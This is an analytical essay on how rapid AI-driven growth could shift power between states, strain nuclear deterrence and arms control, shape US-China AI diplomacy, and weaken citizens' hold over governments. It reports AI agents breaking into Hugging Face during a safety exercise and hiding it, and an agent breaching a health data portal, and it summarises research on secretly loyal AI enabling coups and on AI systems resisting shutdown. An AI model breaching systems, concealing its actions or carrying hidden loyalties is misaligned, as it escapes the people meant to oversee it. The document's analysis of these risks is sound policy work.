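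The difference in investment might not last. If capital could nearly double in a year, American investors would have a strong reason to save more, and they would receive most of the income anyway. Democracies would fall behind mainly if voters taxed these investors heavily to pay for consumption. An authoritarian government could more easily refuse such demands.

History does not clearly show that authoritarian countries grow faster. Knutsen argues in *Playing the long game* that the best recent evidence shows democracies growing faster on average, although some economists find the opposite for the early 2000s. The Soviet Union invested a rising share of its output after 1950, but its growth slowed. One explanation is that it was running short of workers and could not easily replace them with machines.

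Rulers may also have a reason to hold development back. In the model in *Divergence of Modernization* (Park, 2025), education makes people more productive but strengthens a civic culture that threatens the regime. Autocrats therefore invest in education at first and cut back as the country develops.

Both of these obstacles would shrink under full automation. Robots could replace the missing workers, and a ruler who depended on robots would have less need for an educated population. The record of authoritarian states is therefore a poor guide to how fast they would grow in an industrial explosion. They could still waste much of their investment, especially if officials were afraid to report failed projects.

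### How quickly AI spreads today

So far, competitors have copied AI models quickly. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best openly available models were about three months behind the frontier. Soon afterwards it estimated that Chinese models had lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. These estimates rely on benchmarks, which can make a copied model look better than it is in everyday use.

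Companies have also begun to keep some of their best models from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Kokotajlo predicted in 2019 that leading companies would "go quiet", but they still sell very capable models.

The same lag would matter much more if growth accelerated. If output doubled every year and China did everything seven months later than the United States, an otherwise equal American economy would be about 1.5 times as large as China's. If output doubled every month, it would be 128 times as large. Today's short lags are therefore reassuring only if copying speeds up along with growth.

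American export controls have a mixed record. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia designed slower chips to comply with the rules, and a year later the government restricted those too. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence for the H20, another of Nvidia's slower chips, but within months it agreed to allow sales in return for 15% of the revenue. That December, President Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 for a 25% share. The November 2026 rule then tightened control over Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres.

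These reversals make it hard to tell what a consistent policy would have achieved. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his company's main problem was access to chips, not money, so the controls have probably slowed Chinese developers. Those developers have still stayed within months of the American frontier, partly by using smuggled chips and renting restricted ones in foreign data centres.

The controls on chip-making machines have probably had a more lasting effect. ASML cannot sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, so Chinese chipmakers must use older equipment that makes advanced chips more slowly and at higher cost. But the controls give China a reason to develop its own machines, and AI might help it do so sooner.

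China can restrict exports as well. In April 2025 it began to require licences to export several rare earths and the magnets made from them, and Ford had to close a factory in Chicago for a week because it ran short of magnets. An American-led bloc that tried to outgrow China would need its own supply of such parts before it cut off trade. Building that supply would take years and would warn China of the cutoff, which could lead China to respond with its own trade restrictions or, in the worst case, with force.

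## Whether peace between major powers would hold

A country that expects a rival to outgrow it may be tempted to start a preventive war while it can still win, rather than face a stronger opponent later. Many historians think this reasoning contributed to the First World War, because German generals feared that Russia's army would be too strong for them by 1917. Explosive growth could shift power between countries much faster than Russian rearmament did.

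### Why a promise to share may not be enough

War destroys what the two sides could have divided, so both would normally prefer some settlement to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to reach one. They may misjudge each other's strength, because each has reason to bluff. They may also face a commitment problem. A rising state can sincerely offer generous terms, but nothing forces it to keep them once it is stronger. Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power make this problem severe.

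Suppose a declining state and a rising state dispute a territory that yields $100 billion a year. At an interest rate of 5%, owning it forever is worth $2 trillion. A war would cost the declining state $200 billion, and the winner would keep the territory for good. The declining state now has a 70% chance of winning, so fighting is worth $1.2 trillion to it. If that chance fell to 40%, fighting would be worth only $600 billion, and the rising state would have no reason to offer it more than that.

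If this shift takes a year, the most the rising state can offer in the meantime is the whole year's income. The declining state would then end the year with $700 billion, compared with $1.26 trillion if it fought now and earned interest on the proceeds, so it fights. Both states would do better if the rising one could commit to paying another $560 billion, but it cannot.

A slower shift changes the result. To prefer peace, the declining state must receive $60 billion in the first year (the interest on $1.2 trillion) plus whatever value its military position loses that year.

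| Time for its chance of winning to fall from 70% to 40% | Loss in the first year | Payment needed in the first year | Result if only $100 billion is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | $20 billion | $80 billion | Peace |
| 15 years | $40 billion | $100 billion | Peace, but only just |
| 10 years | $60 billion | $120 billion | War |
| 3 years | $200 billion | $260 billion | War |
| 1 year | $600 billion | $660 billion | War |

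A tenfold acceleration, like the one MacAskill and Moorhouse expect in technology, would compress the peaceful 30-year shift into three years and lead to war.

But war can be so costly that even a very fast shift in power does not justify it. If the war would cost the declining state $1.35 trillion, fighting now would be worth only $50 billion, so the state would rather collect one year's income from the territory and then lose all of it. The damage from a nuclear war would far exceed the value of almost anything two states could dispute.

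To be worth fighting, the war also has to stop the rival's rise. If it only delayed the shift by two years, the declining state could gain at most two more years of income, or $200 billion, which is no more than even the cheaper war would cost.

States have often let rivals overtake them. Britain, for example, did not fight to stop the rise of the United States. American officials discussed attacking the Soviet Union before it had many nuclear weapons, and China before its first nuclear test in 1964, but decided against both. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that a state can often deter a rival from arming by threatening war if it can see what the rival is doing, and that preventive war is more likely if it cannot. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which targeted weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. This precedent is worrying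 for AI because a satellite can photograph a data centre but cannot show what its chips are computing.

### From factories to weapons

If production doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead would produce four times as much as its rival, including weapons. Binder adds that an automated economy would need few people to build or use weapons, so even a country with a small population could field a very large force.

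Arsenals would change more slowly than production. Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles and build five a year. One then doubles its production every year, and the other starts doing so two years later. After three years they have 170 and 120 missiles, and after five years they have 410 and 180. A preventive war would be most tempting to the second country in the first few years, when it could see the gap coming and still fight on fairly equal terms.

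Nuclear weapons weaken the link between production and power. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). China can still deter both, because either country would have to expect some Chinese warheads to survive its attack and reach its own cities.

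New technology could threaten this ability to retaliate. Suppose a country has 200 warheads. If an attacker can destroy 90% of them on the ground and intercept half of the rest, ten reach their targets. If better sensors let the attacker destroy 98% on the ground and better missile defences let it intercept 90% of the rest, it can expect at most one to get through. A cyberattack on the command system might also stop the order to launch.

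Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimate in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that the chance of an American submarine-launched warhead destroying a hardened missile silo had already risen from 9% in 1985 to 80% by 2017. Missile defence has so far been less of a threat to nuclear deterrence, partly because adding warheads usually costs less than adding interceptors. A country with four times its rival's production might be able to afford the interceptors anyway.

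In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani doubt that AI will make nuclear retaliation impossible, because a first strike would have to be nearly perfect. The attacker would have to find every submarine and mobile launcher at nearly the same moment, without having tested the whole plan. The defender could also use AI to hide its forces or build better decoys. Their argument is convincing if the two sides have similar technology, but less so if one is decades ahead.

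Fear of a first strike can be dangerous even if such a strike is impossible. Leaders who believed they were about to lose their deterrent might build more warheads, let junior officers launch them, or plan to fire as soon as their radars indicated an attack.

Cheap drones can threaten nuclear forces too. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 drones into Russia in trucks and attacked several air bases, one of them more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. By American estimates the drones hit about 20 aircraft, including bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine was trying to stop conventional bombing, but a nuclear power might not always be able to tell such an attack from one aimed at its nuclear forces.

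Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that AI could give small groups, or even individuals, biological weapons capabilities that only advanced state laboratories once had. The threat of retaliation does not deter attackers whom nobody can identify, and a government might blame the wrong country. Arms treaties would help little. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after joining the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. Governments can get more protection from domestic measures, such as requiring companies that make DNA to screen orders, restricting the information AI models provide, and detecting outbreaks early.

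### Less time to decide

A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, which leaves a president perhaps ten minutes to respond. In 1983 a Soviet computer system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved many more.

If weapons become faster and more numerous, governments will be under pressure to let machines make such judgements. China's military wants to use AI to decide faster than its opponents, according to Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. He says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make. If one side saves time by relying on machines, the other has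 a reason to do the same.

The Chinese research center Tsinghua CISS calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic and recommends red lines that both countries can accept. An AI system that helps check whether an attack warning is real might even make war less likely, whereas one that recommends a launch would be far more dangerous.

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), RAND's Jim Mitre and Joel Predd list five ways AI itself could cause a conflict: decisive new weapons, broader shifts in power, non-experts who can build weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act on their own, and instability. They note that the pursuit of AGI could cause instability even if nobody achieves it, because governments act on what they expect.

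Another RAND study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (2025), examines the incentives to strike first. The risk depends on how much leaders expect AI to shift the balance of power, whether they think an attack would prevent the shift, and how much they expect to lose by attacking. These factors match those in the numerical example, and they rarely all favour an attack at once. Leaders today have little reason to believe that attacking data centres would solve their problem, since nobody knows how large the shift will be and the other side could rebuild.

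### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think a state could threaten a smaller attack to keep its rivals from getting too far ahead. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, make this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that a state close to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would frighten its rivals, because it might dominate them if it kept control of the AI and would put everyone in danger if it lost control.

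The rivals would therefore sabotage the project. They could begin by spying on it, then secretly tamper with its models or chips, then launch open cyberattacks on its data centres or power supply, and bomb them as a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They believe it already roughly describes the situation between the major powers. To make it stable, they want states to agree on which projects are unacceptable, build data centres away from cities, and eventually allow some inspection. Their wider strategy includes keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and making more chips at home.

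The plan depends on knowing what a rival is doing. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a government might miss a rival's real breakthrough, or attack because of an imaginary one. Counting China's chips, for example, would not have shown how efficiently DeepSeek used them. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that spies can also recruit employees and read a company's messages. That is a good answer while thousands of people work on AI. It would be weaker if AI did most of the research, because spies would then have few people to recruit, as Kokotajlo argues.

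Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney add in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that there is no obvious point at which to strike. Everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion, but AI improves gradually. Hendrycks and colleagues would draw the line at a project in which AI systems improve AI with little human involvement. It is hard to tell whether a company has reached that point. Anthropic has announced that AI doubled the company's pace of progress, yet people still direct its research. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can deter even when the line is vague, as they often did during the Cold War. A vague line does discourage a cautious government, but it is also easier to cross by accident.

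Sabotage could also start the war it was supposed to prevent, a criticism RAND researchers made in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Mutual assured destruction relies on the threat to retaliate against an attacker, whereas under MAIM a state threatens to attack a country that has not attacked anyone. The target might retaliate, especially if people died. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to start with covert measures and prefer the least violent one that worked. However, a government that discovered foreign code in its power grid might not know whether the intruder wanted to stop an AI project or prepare for an invasion.

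Finally, the target could spread its work over many data centres or build them underground. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that underground ones would be expensive, take years to build and remain vulnerable to cyberattack. But leading companies already use many sites, and AI researchers could work in any of them. Robot factories would be even harder to stop. A country with thousands of them could keep growing even if sabotage halted its AI research.

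Sabotage delays a leading state only for a limited time. If production doubled every year and the leader was two years ahead, sabotage that set it back six months would reduce its production from four times its rival's to 2.8 times. The rival would have to keep attacking, and the leader would learn from each attack how to protect itself. MAIM gives states an easier way to act on the incentive for preventive attack, but does not remove that incentive. Its best use would be to persuade a leading state to negotiate.

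### Making peace worth more than war

The most reliable protection is an arsenal that would survive a first strike, because it keeps war very damaging for an attacker no matter how fast power shifts. Submarines, mobile launchers and backup communications help. A stronger country would have to let its rival keep the ability to retaliate, even if it had the means to remove it. It could show restraint by limiting missile defences or keeping submarine-hunting forces away from the rival's submarines.

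However, nuclear weapons do not settle smaller disputes, and most countries have none. A leading country could blockade a neighbour or take over unclaimed resources in space, and its rival would have to decide whether to risk nuclear war over each step.

Sharing the gains would help if the leader could not take them back. In the numerical example, the rising state could keep the peace by handing over $560 billion of assets within the first year, and it would still end up richer than if it had fought. Promises of future payments would not work, because the rising state could stop paying once it was stronger. Chips and robots on the declining state's territory would be more credible, and they would help that state keep up. Shares in the leader's AI companies, as in Bostrom's open global investment, would be less secure, because the leader could seize them.

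Mutual dependence can have a similar effect, since a leader that needs its rival's magnets or chip-making machines would lose a lot by going to war. But this would protect the rival only until the leader had replaced those suppliers.

### How long arms control takes

States could also agree to limit the shift itself, by capping weapons or the computing power behind them. Such agreements can take a long time to negotiate, as they did in the Cold War. The last column shows how much an economy that doubled every year would grow during talks of that length.

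| Treaty | Length of talks | How the parties could check it | Growth during the talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban (1963) | 4 years 9 months | Seismic, air and satellite monitoring | 27-fold |
| SALT I agreements (1972) | 2 years 6 months | Mainly satellites | 6-fold |
| Intermediate-range missiles (1987) | 6 years | Inspections, with inspectors stationed at missile factories | 64-fold |
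| START I (1991) | 9 years 1 month | Inspections, data exchanges and missile test data | More than 500-fold |
| New START (2010) | 11 months | Up to 18 inspections a year | Almost 2-fold |

Verification often determined what the parties could agree on. They left underground explosions out of the test ban because they could not agree on the number of inspections. SALT I limited missile launchers, which satellites could count, but not the warheads inside the missiles. Under the 1987 treaty, Soviet inspectors spent 13 years outside a missile plant in Utah, and American inspectors did the same in Votkinsk, Russia.

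New START took less than a year to negotiate, largely because both sides could reuse the definitions and procedures of START I. This is a strong reason to develop ways of verifying AI agreements before governments want to sign one. But a working inspection system does not guarantee that an agreement will last. New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

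Advanced chips would be easier to limit than drones, which thousands of ordinary factories could make. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that chips regularly store a record of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and check that the records matched the training the owner had declared. If a country used 1% of its chips for forbidden training, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of those chips about 95% of the time. The method works only if inspectors know where all the chips are, so they would also have to track chips from the factory.

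A fixed limit on computing power would soon become too loose. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the computation needed to train a model of given ability falls about threefold a year. After three years, the same limit would allow a model that would have needed 27 times as much computation when the limit was set. The fall would be faster during a technology explosion, so negotiators would have to give someone the power to lower the limit without a new treaty.

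Such a treaty would also have to be acceptable to both the leader and its rivals. China refuses to limit its nuclear weapons until the United States and Russia have cut theirs substantially, as Kang explains in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. A country behind in AI would likewise object to a limit that preserved the gap, and the leader would object to one that closed it. An agreement would be easier to reach while neither side was sure who would lead.

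### What the United States and China have agreed

Hotlines are much easier to arrange than limits. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Americans needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode an important message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, which would be more than a third of a crisis that lasted only 31 hours. The two countries set up a direct line the next year. But a hotline is only useful if someone answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

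American and Chinese leaders first discussed an emergency channel for AI in 2023, in Woodside, California. The follow-up meeting in Geneva in May 2024 went badly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security advisor, said that the Chinese see any American proposal to limit a technology as "a trap". Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that the delegations were also mismatched, since the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials.

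In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement would still allow AI to analyse warnings or advise commanders, so it was narrower than the Los Angeles Times's description of it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. The Geneva channel did not survive the change of American president, mainly because of how the Biden administration had staffed it, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

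The Trump administration had little interest in such talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model showed how well AI could break into computer systems. On 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits. China confirmed both the next day but called the talks an "AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are otherwise nearly identical.

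Recent accidents show how the channel could be useful. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* recalls that nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If an American agent breached a Chinese hospital's systems, China might mistake it for a deliberate attack. A quick warning could prevent that misunderstanding if China believed it.

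Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other and assign technical staff to do it. They would also have to protect sensitive information, because an accident report could reveal what a model can do.

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

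Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should be involved in "any military decisions" that use AI. In the same interview he said that no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). These rules are very different, because the second would let a drone choose its own targets once a general had approved the operation.

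VOA found no mention of this agreement in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. In China's more general account, Xi called for the two countries to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

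The three-way meeting with President Putin the same day produced no limits on nuclear weapons either. The leaders repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised further talks on nuclear risks. Xi also proposed a mechanism for the three countries to communicate in a crisis.

These measures mostly address the danger of misunderstanding. Governments can use a hotline to explain an accident, but not to reassure a country that expects to be much weaker in five years. To provide that reassurance, the two governments would have to discuss chips, and their positions on chips are moving further apart. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department announced its new restrictions on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad. China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain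 chip row*. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most that the relationship allows.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The trade truce between their countries ends on 10 January 2027, as Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) reports.

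## Whether governments would still answer to their citizens

A government that feared a foreign rival used to need its own people to pay for the army, serve in it, run the ministries and produce everything else. Each of these groups could refuse or ask for something in return. Britain gave the vote to all men over 21 and many women over 30 in 1918, in the last year of a war that had required almost everyone's effort. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men too young to vote.

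Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that relying on people's work may do more than elections to keep governments serving their citizens. This reliance restrains dictators too, since even they need people to staff their security forces. Under full automation, machines could do all of this work.

### How people can refuse

A government funded by taxes on wages collects more when its people earn more, so it has a reason to pay for schools and keep the courts fair. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments would lose this reason once most of their money came from AI. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75%, and Drago and Laine would see a similar reliance on AI companies in other countries as a warning.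 Those companies could then demand favours from the government, as taxpayers once demanded rights.

Soldiers and police officers can disobey, and they often have relatives among the people an order would hurt. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, many soldiers were slow to carry out their orders. Within three hours, 190 members of parliament had reached the chamber and voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court later cited the soldiers' reluctance as one reason the vote could take place.

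Automation reduces the number of people who have a chance to refuse an unlawful order. Suppose each person who helps carry out such an order independently has a 5% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is 0.6% if the order needs 100 people, but 77% if it needs five people and a fleet of machines. In practice, people influence one another, so refusals tend to come all at once or not at all, but a plan that needs fewer people is still easier to keep secret.

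Officials and workers can also bring down a government. In March 1920 nationalist officers and politicians occupied Berlin and declared a new German government. It collapsed within days because civil servants refused to work for it and a general strike shut down much of the country. If AI had staffed the ministries and robots had run the power stations, the plotters could have ignored the civil servants' refusal and the strike.

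People would lose this influence in stages. If physical work is harder to automate than office work, as Davidson and Hadshar expect, a government could replace its tax officials years before its police.

### The oil curse

Some governments already depend on income that few people help to produce. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most of them sell oil. The usual theory is that oil money weakens demands for democracy by letting a ruler keep taxes low and public spending high, and that it also lets the ruler buy the loyalty of the armed forces. Researchers disagree about how large these effects are.

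Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, compared each country with its own past, using data going back to 1800. If oil harmed democracy, countries should have become less democratic as they came to rely on it more. Haber and Menaldo found no such pattern, and in many of their tests more oil was associated with more democracy.

*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and found that oil did hold back democracy, but only from about 1980. Foreign companies kept much of the profit until governments nationalised the industry in the 1970s. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of those producing at least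 $100 worth of oil per person, and at five times the rate of those producing at least $500 worth.

Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, so comparing them with their own past shows no harm to democracy from oil. Andersen and Ross point out that countries without oil democratized much faster.

The size of the effect is less certain. In one model, an additional $2,600 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years if the change came in 1980, but by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. Even with the later date, oil explains less than 5% of the variation in democracy over time within the countries it affects.

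*More Oil, Less Democracy* (Tsui 2011) studies oil discoveries, which depend more on geology than on politics. It finds that discovering 100 billion barrels, about as much as Iraq originally had, leaves a country's level of democracy almost 20 percentage points below its trend after three decades. The estimate is less precise when Tsui measures discoveries per person.

*The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) compares each of 12 countries, after its oil discoveries peaked, with a weighted mix of similar countries that had made no such discoveries. Democracy was on average 8% lower in the 12 countries, but it did not change significantly in India or Colombia, which were already quite democratic.

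The most useful test for a comparison with AI is what happens when oil revenue falls. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 countries whose oil production peaked and then fell for at least a decade. Fifteen years after the peak, their democracy scores were about 9 percentage points above the trend. The rise was about 13 points in countries that peaked after 1980 and about 8 points in those that peaked earlier, though the smaller rise could have been chance.

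In the former oil states, government revenue fell by about 10 percentage points of GDP within ten years of the oil peak, while protests for democracy increased and elections became more competitive. This fits the theory that rulers make concessions when they need their people's money, but it does not prove it. Something else that happened at the same time could have caused the political changes, although Andersen and colleagues consider that unlikely. These states also remained much less democratic than countries that had never had much oil.

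Studies disagree about whether oil hinders democracy. *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* (O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent) found no robust long-run link between oil income per person and three measures of democracy and civil rights. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov, 2013) combined the results of earlier studies and found a negative link overall, but one that varied a lot between regions and political systems. *Oil “Rents” and Political Development* (Brooks and Kurtz) reports that some researchers think oil simply stabilises whatever regime is already in power. This would explain much of the disagreement, and it is consistent with the review in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013), which concluded that oil makes authoritarian regimes last longer.

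Norway is the best-known exception. It had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil, with capable officials, little corruption and a press that watched the government closely.

Autocracies also differ in how much they share with their citizens. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept most of the money, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that such differences arise because rulers share more when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine argue that AI surveillance and armed drones could remove this fear.

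### What oil can tell us about AI

The evidence on oil suggests that government revenue that does not depend on citizens probably helps autocrats stay in power, but does not usually destroy a well-established democracy. A country with strong institutions before full automation would therefore have a better chance of keeping them.

Drago and Laine expect AI to do more harm than oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, while AI would keep improving. Oil states also still need people as soldiers and officials. These differences are a good reason to think the oil studies understate the danger, but nobody can use the studies to estimate how large it would be, because no oil state has ever been able to do without its people.

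Who receives the money may also matter. Income from AI now goes mainly to private companies, as oil income did before the 1970s. Andersen and Ross found no strong sign of a resource curse in that period. They suspect nationalisation caused the later curse but could not prove it. If they are right, a government that took over the AI industry to share its profits could become less accountable to its citizens, as oil states did. Giving the shares directly to citizens would be safer.

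### A seizure of power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for Forethought, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could let a small group take power even in an established democracy. The group might be a head of government and a few allies, military commanders or the leaders of an AI company. The report identifies three main risk factors:

- AI systems in the government or armed forces might obey particular people instead of the law.
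- Someone might secretly train AI systems to serve them, and those systems could pass on this loyalty when they helped to build their successors.
- A few people might have exclusive access to much better AI than everyone else, which would give them an advantage in planning, persuasion and cyberattacks.

Explosive growth would make exclusive access to the technology more dangerous, because even a short lead would give a larger advantage. A coup would also not require automating the whole army, since a leader who already commanded it would only have to replace the people likely to disobey.

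The argument is plausible, but its main evidence is historical. Coups have failed when too many people refused to cooperate, and AI could make their cooperation unnecessary. Nobody has yet seized power this way, and no country has an army that could operate without people. Courts, journalists and opposition parties would also have AI, which could help them discover a plot. That would protect them only if their AI were nearly as good as the plotters' and the plotters had not tampered with it.

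### A gradual loss of influence

Citizens could also lose their influence without a coup. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment. A ministry that uses AI works faster and costs less, and a country that insists on human officials and soldiers falls behind its rivals, so each decision to hand over more work is reasonable by itself. Elections would continue, but politicians would ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. A minister could still reject a proposal, but she would probably need another AI to understand it.

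Citizens could lose influence over their government even while their lives seemed to improve, with less crime and better public services. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish this relative loss of influence from an absolute one, in which people can no longer protect their freedom or obtain basic necessities. They argue that even if someone noticed the danger in time, resistance would be difficult because economic and political power reinforce each other. Companies that profited from automation could spend the money on lobbying and advertising against limits on it.

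Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account leaves out people's ability to organise. In that account, every change makes the next one worse, and nobody mounts serious opposition. But people act on what they expect to happen, just as customers who think a healthy bank will fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Opposition to data centres in Texas and Virginia, for example, began long before AI had replaced most workers.

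Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives. If so, citizens seem less likely to lose influence quietly and gradually, but conflict is not necessarily safer. It might lead to better rules, or it might give a government an excuse for emergency powers.

Critics can also reply that people's rights do not depend only on their economic usefulness. Retired people do little paid work and no military service, yet OECD governments spend roughly 8% of GDP on their pensions. Courts protect the property of heirs who have never had a job. Institutions can also stop a powerful elite. Political Violence at Glance's *Was the End of the Cold War the Beginning of the Oil Curse?* (2018) describes how Georgia's Supreme Court annulled an election after mass protests, which kept a former Soviet elite from consolidating its power.

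This is a strong reply as long as people run the courts and the police. Pensioners can vote, but they also have working children, and the officials who count their votes expect to retire one day. A judge's ruling has an effect only if someone enforces it, so if machines enforce rulings, rights depend on whose instructions the machines follow.

### Legal rights for AI systems

AI systems would have more power of their own if they could own property, sign contracts or vote. Kulveit and colleagues mention that some might in effect own themselves. The law does not currently treat AI systems as persons, and Idaho and Utah have passed laws to keep it that way. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons", but more than 150 experts objected, partly because manufacturers could use this status to avoid paying for damage their robots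 caused.

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue for giving AI systems limited rights in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). An AI system that people can switch off or retrain at will may have little to lose by fighting them. If it could own property and enforce contracts, it would gain more from trade than from conflict. They do not think it would also need the right to vote. Companies can already own property and make contracts, so the law could build on existing rules.

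However, contracts would give an AI a reason for peace only while people had something to offer in return. If AI systems had property rights, they could also come to own most wealth without any conflict. Suppose they owned 1% of all capital and reinvested all their returns, doubling their capital every year. If people earned the same rate of return but consumed half of it, their capital would grow by 50% a year, and AI systems would own half of all capital after about 16 years.

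Votes would be far more dangerous, because copying software is cheap. Anyone with enough computers could create a majority.

AI systems might also come to have interests that deserve protection for their own sake. A government could protect them without giving them power over people, just as animals have some legal protection from cruelty but cannot own land or vote. Ownership is harder to undo than such protection, because taking property from a capable AI could start the conflict that Salib and Goldstein want to avoid.

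### Safeguards and how far governments have adopted them

The most direct protection against a coup is to design government and military AI to obey the law rather than whoever is in charge. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents should refuse to break the law even when their users order them to. This would replace some of the protection that soldiers now provide. But the law is often unclear, a ruler may be able to change it, and an army whose machines refused too often could lose a war. At least two branches of government would need to control how the machines were trained.

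No government is known to have adopted such a requirement for its armed forces. A 2023 US Defense Department directive requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons. This keeps people involved but does not stop a commander from giving an unlawful order, and the department can change the directive on its own. The European Union's AI Act exempts military and national security uses.

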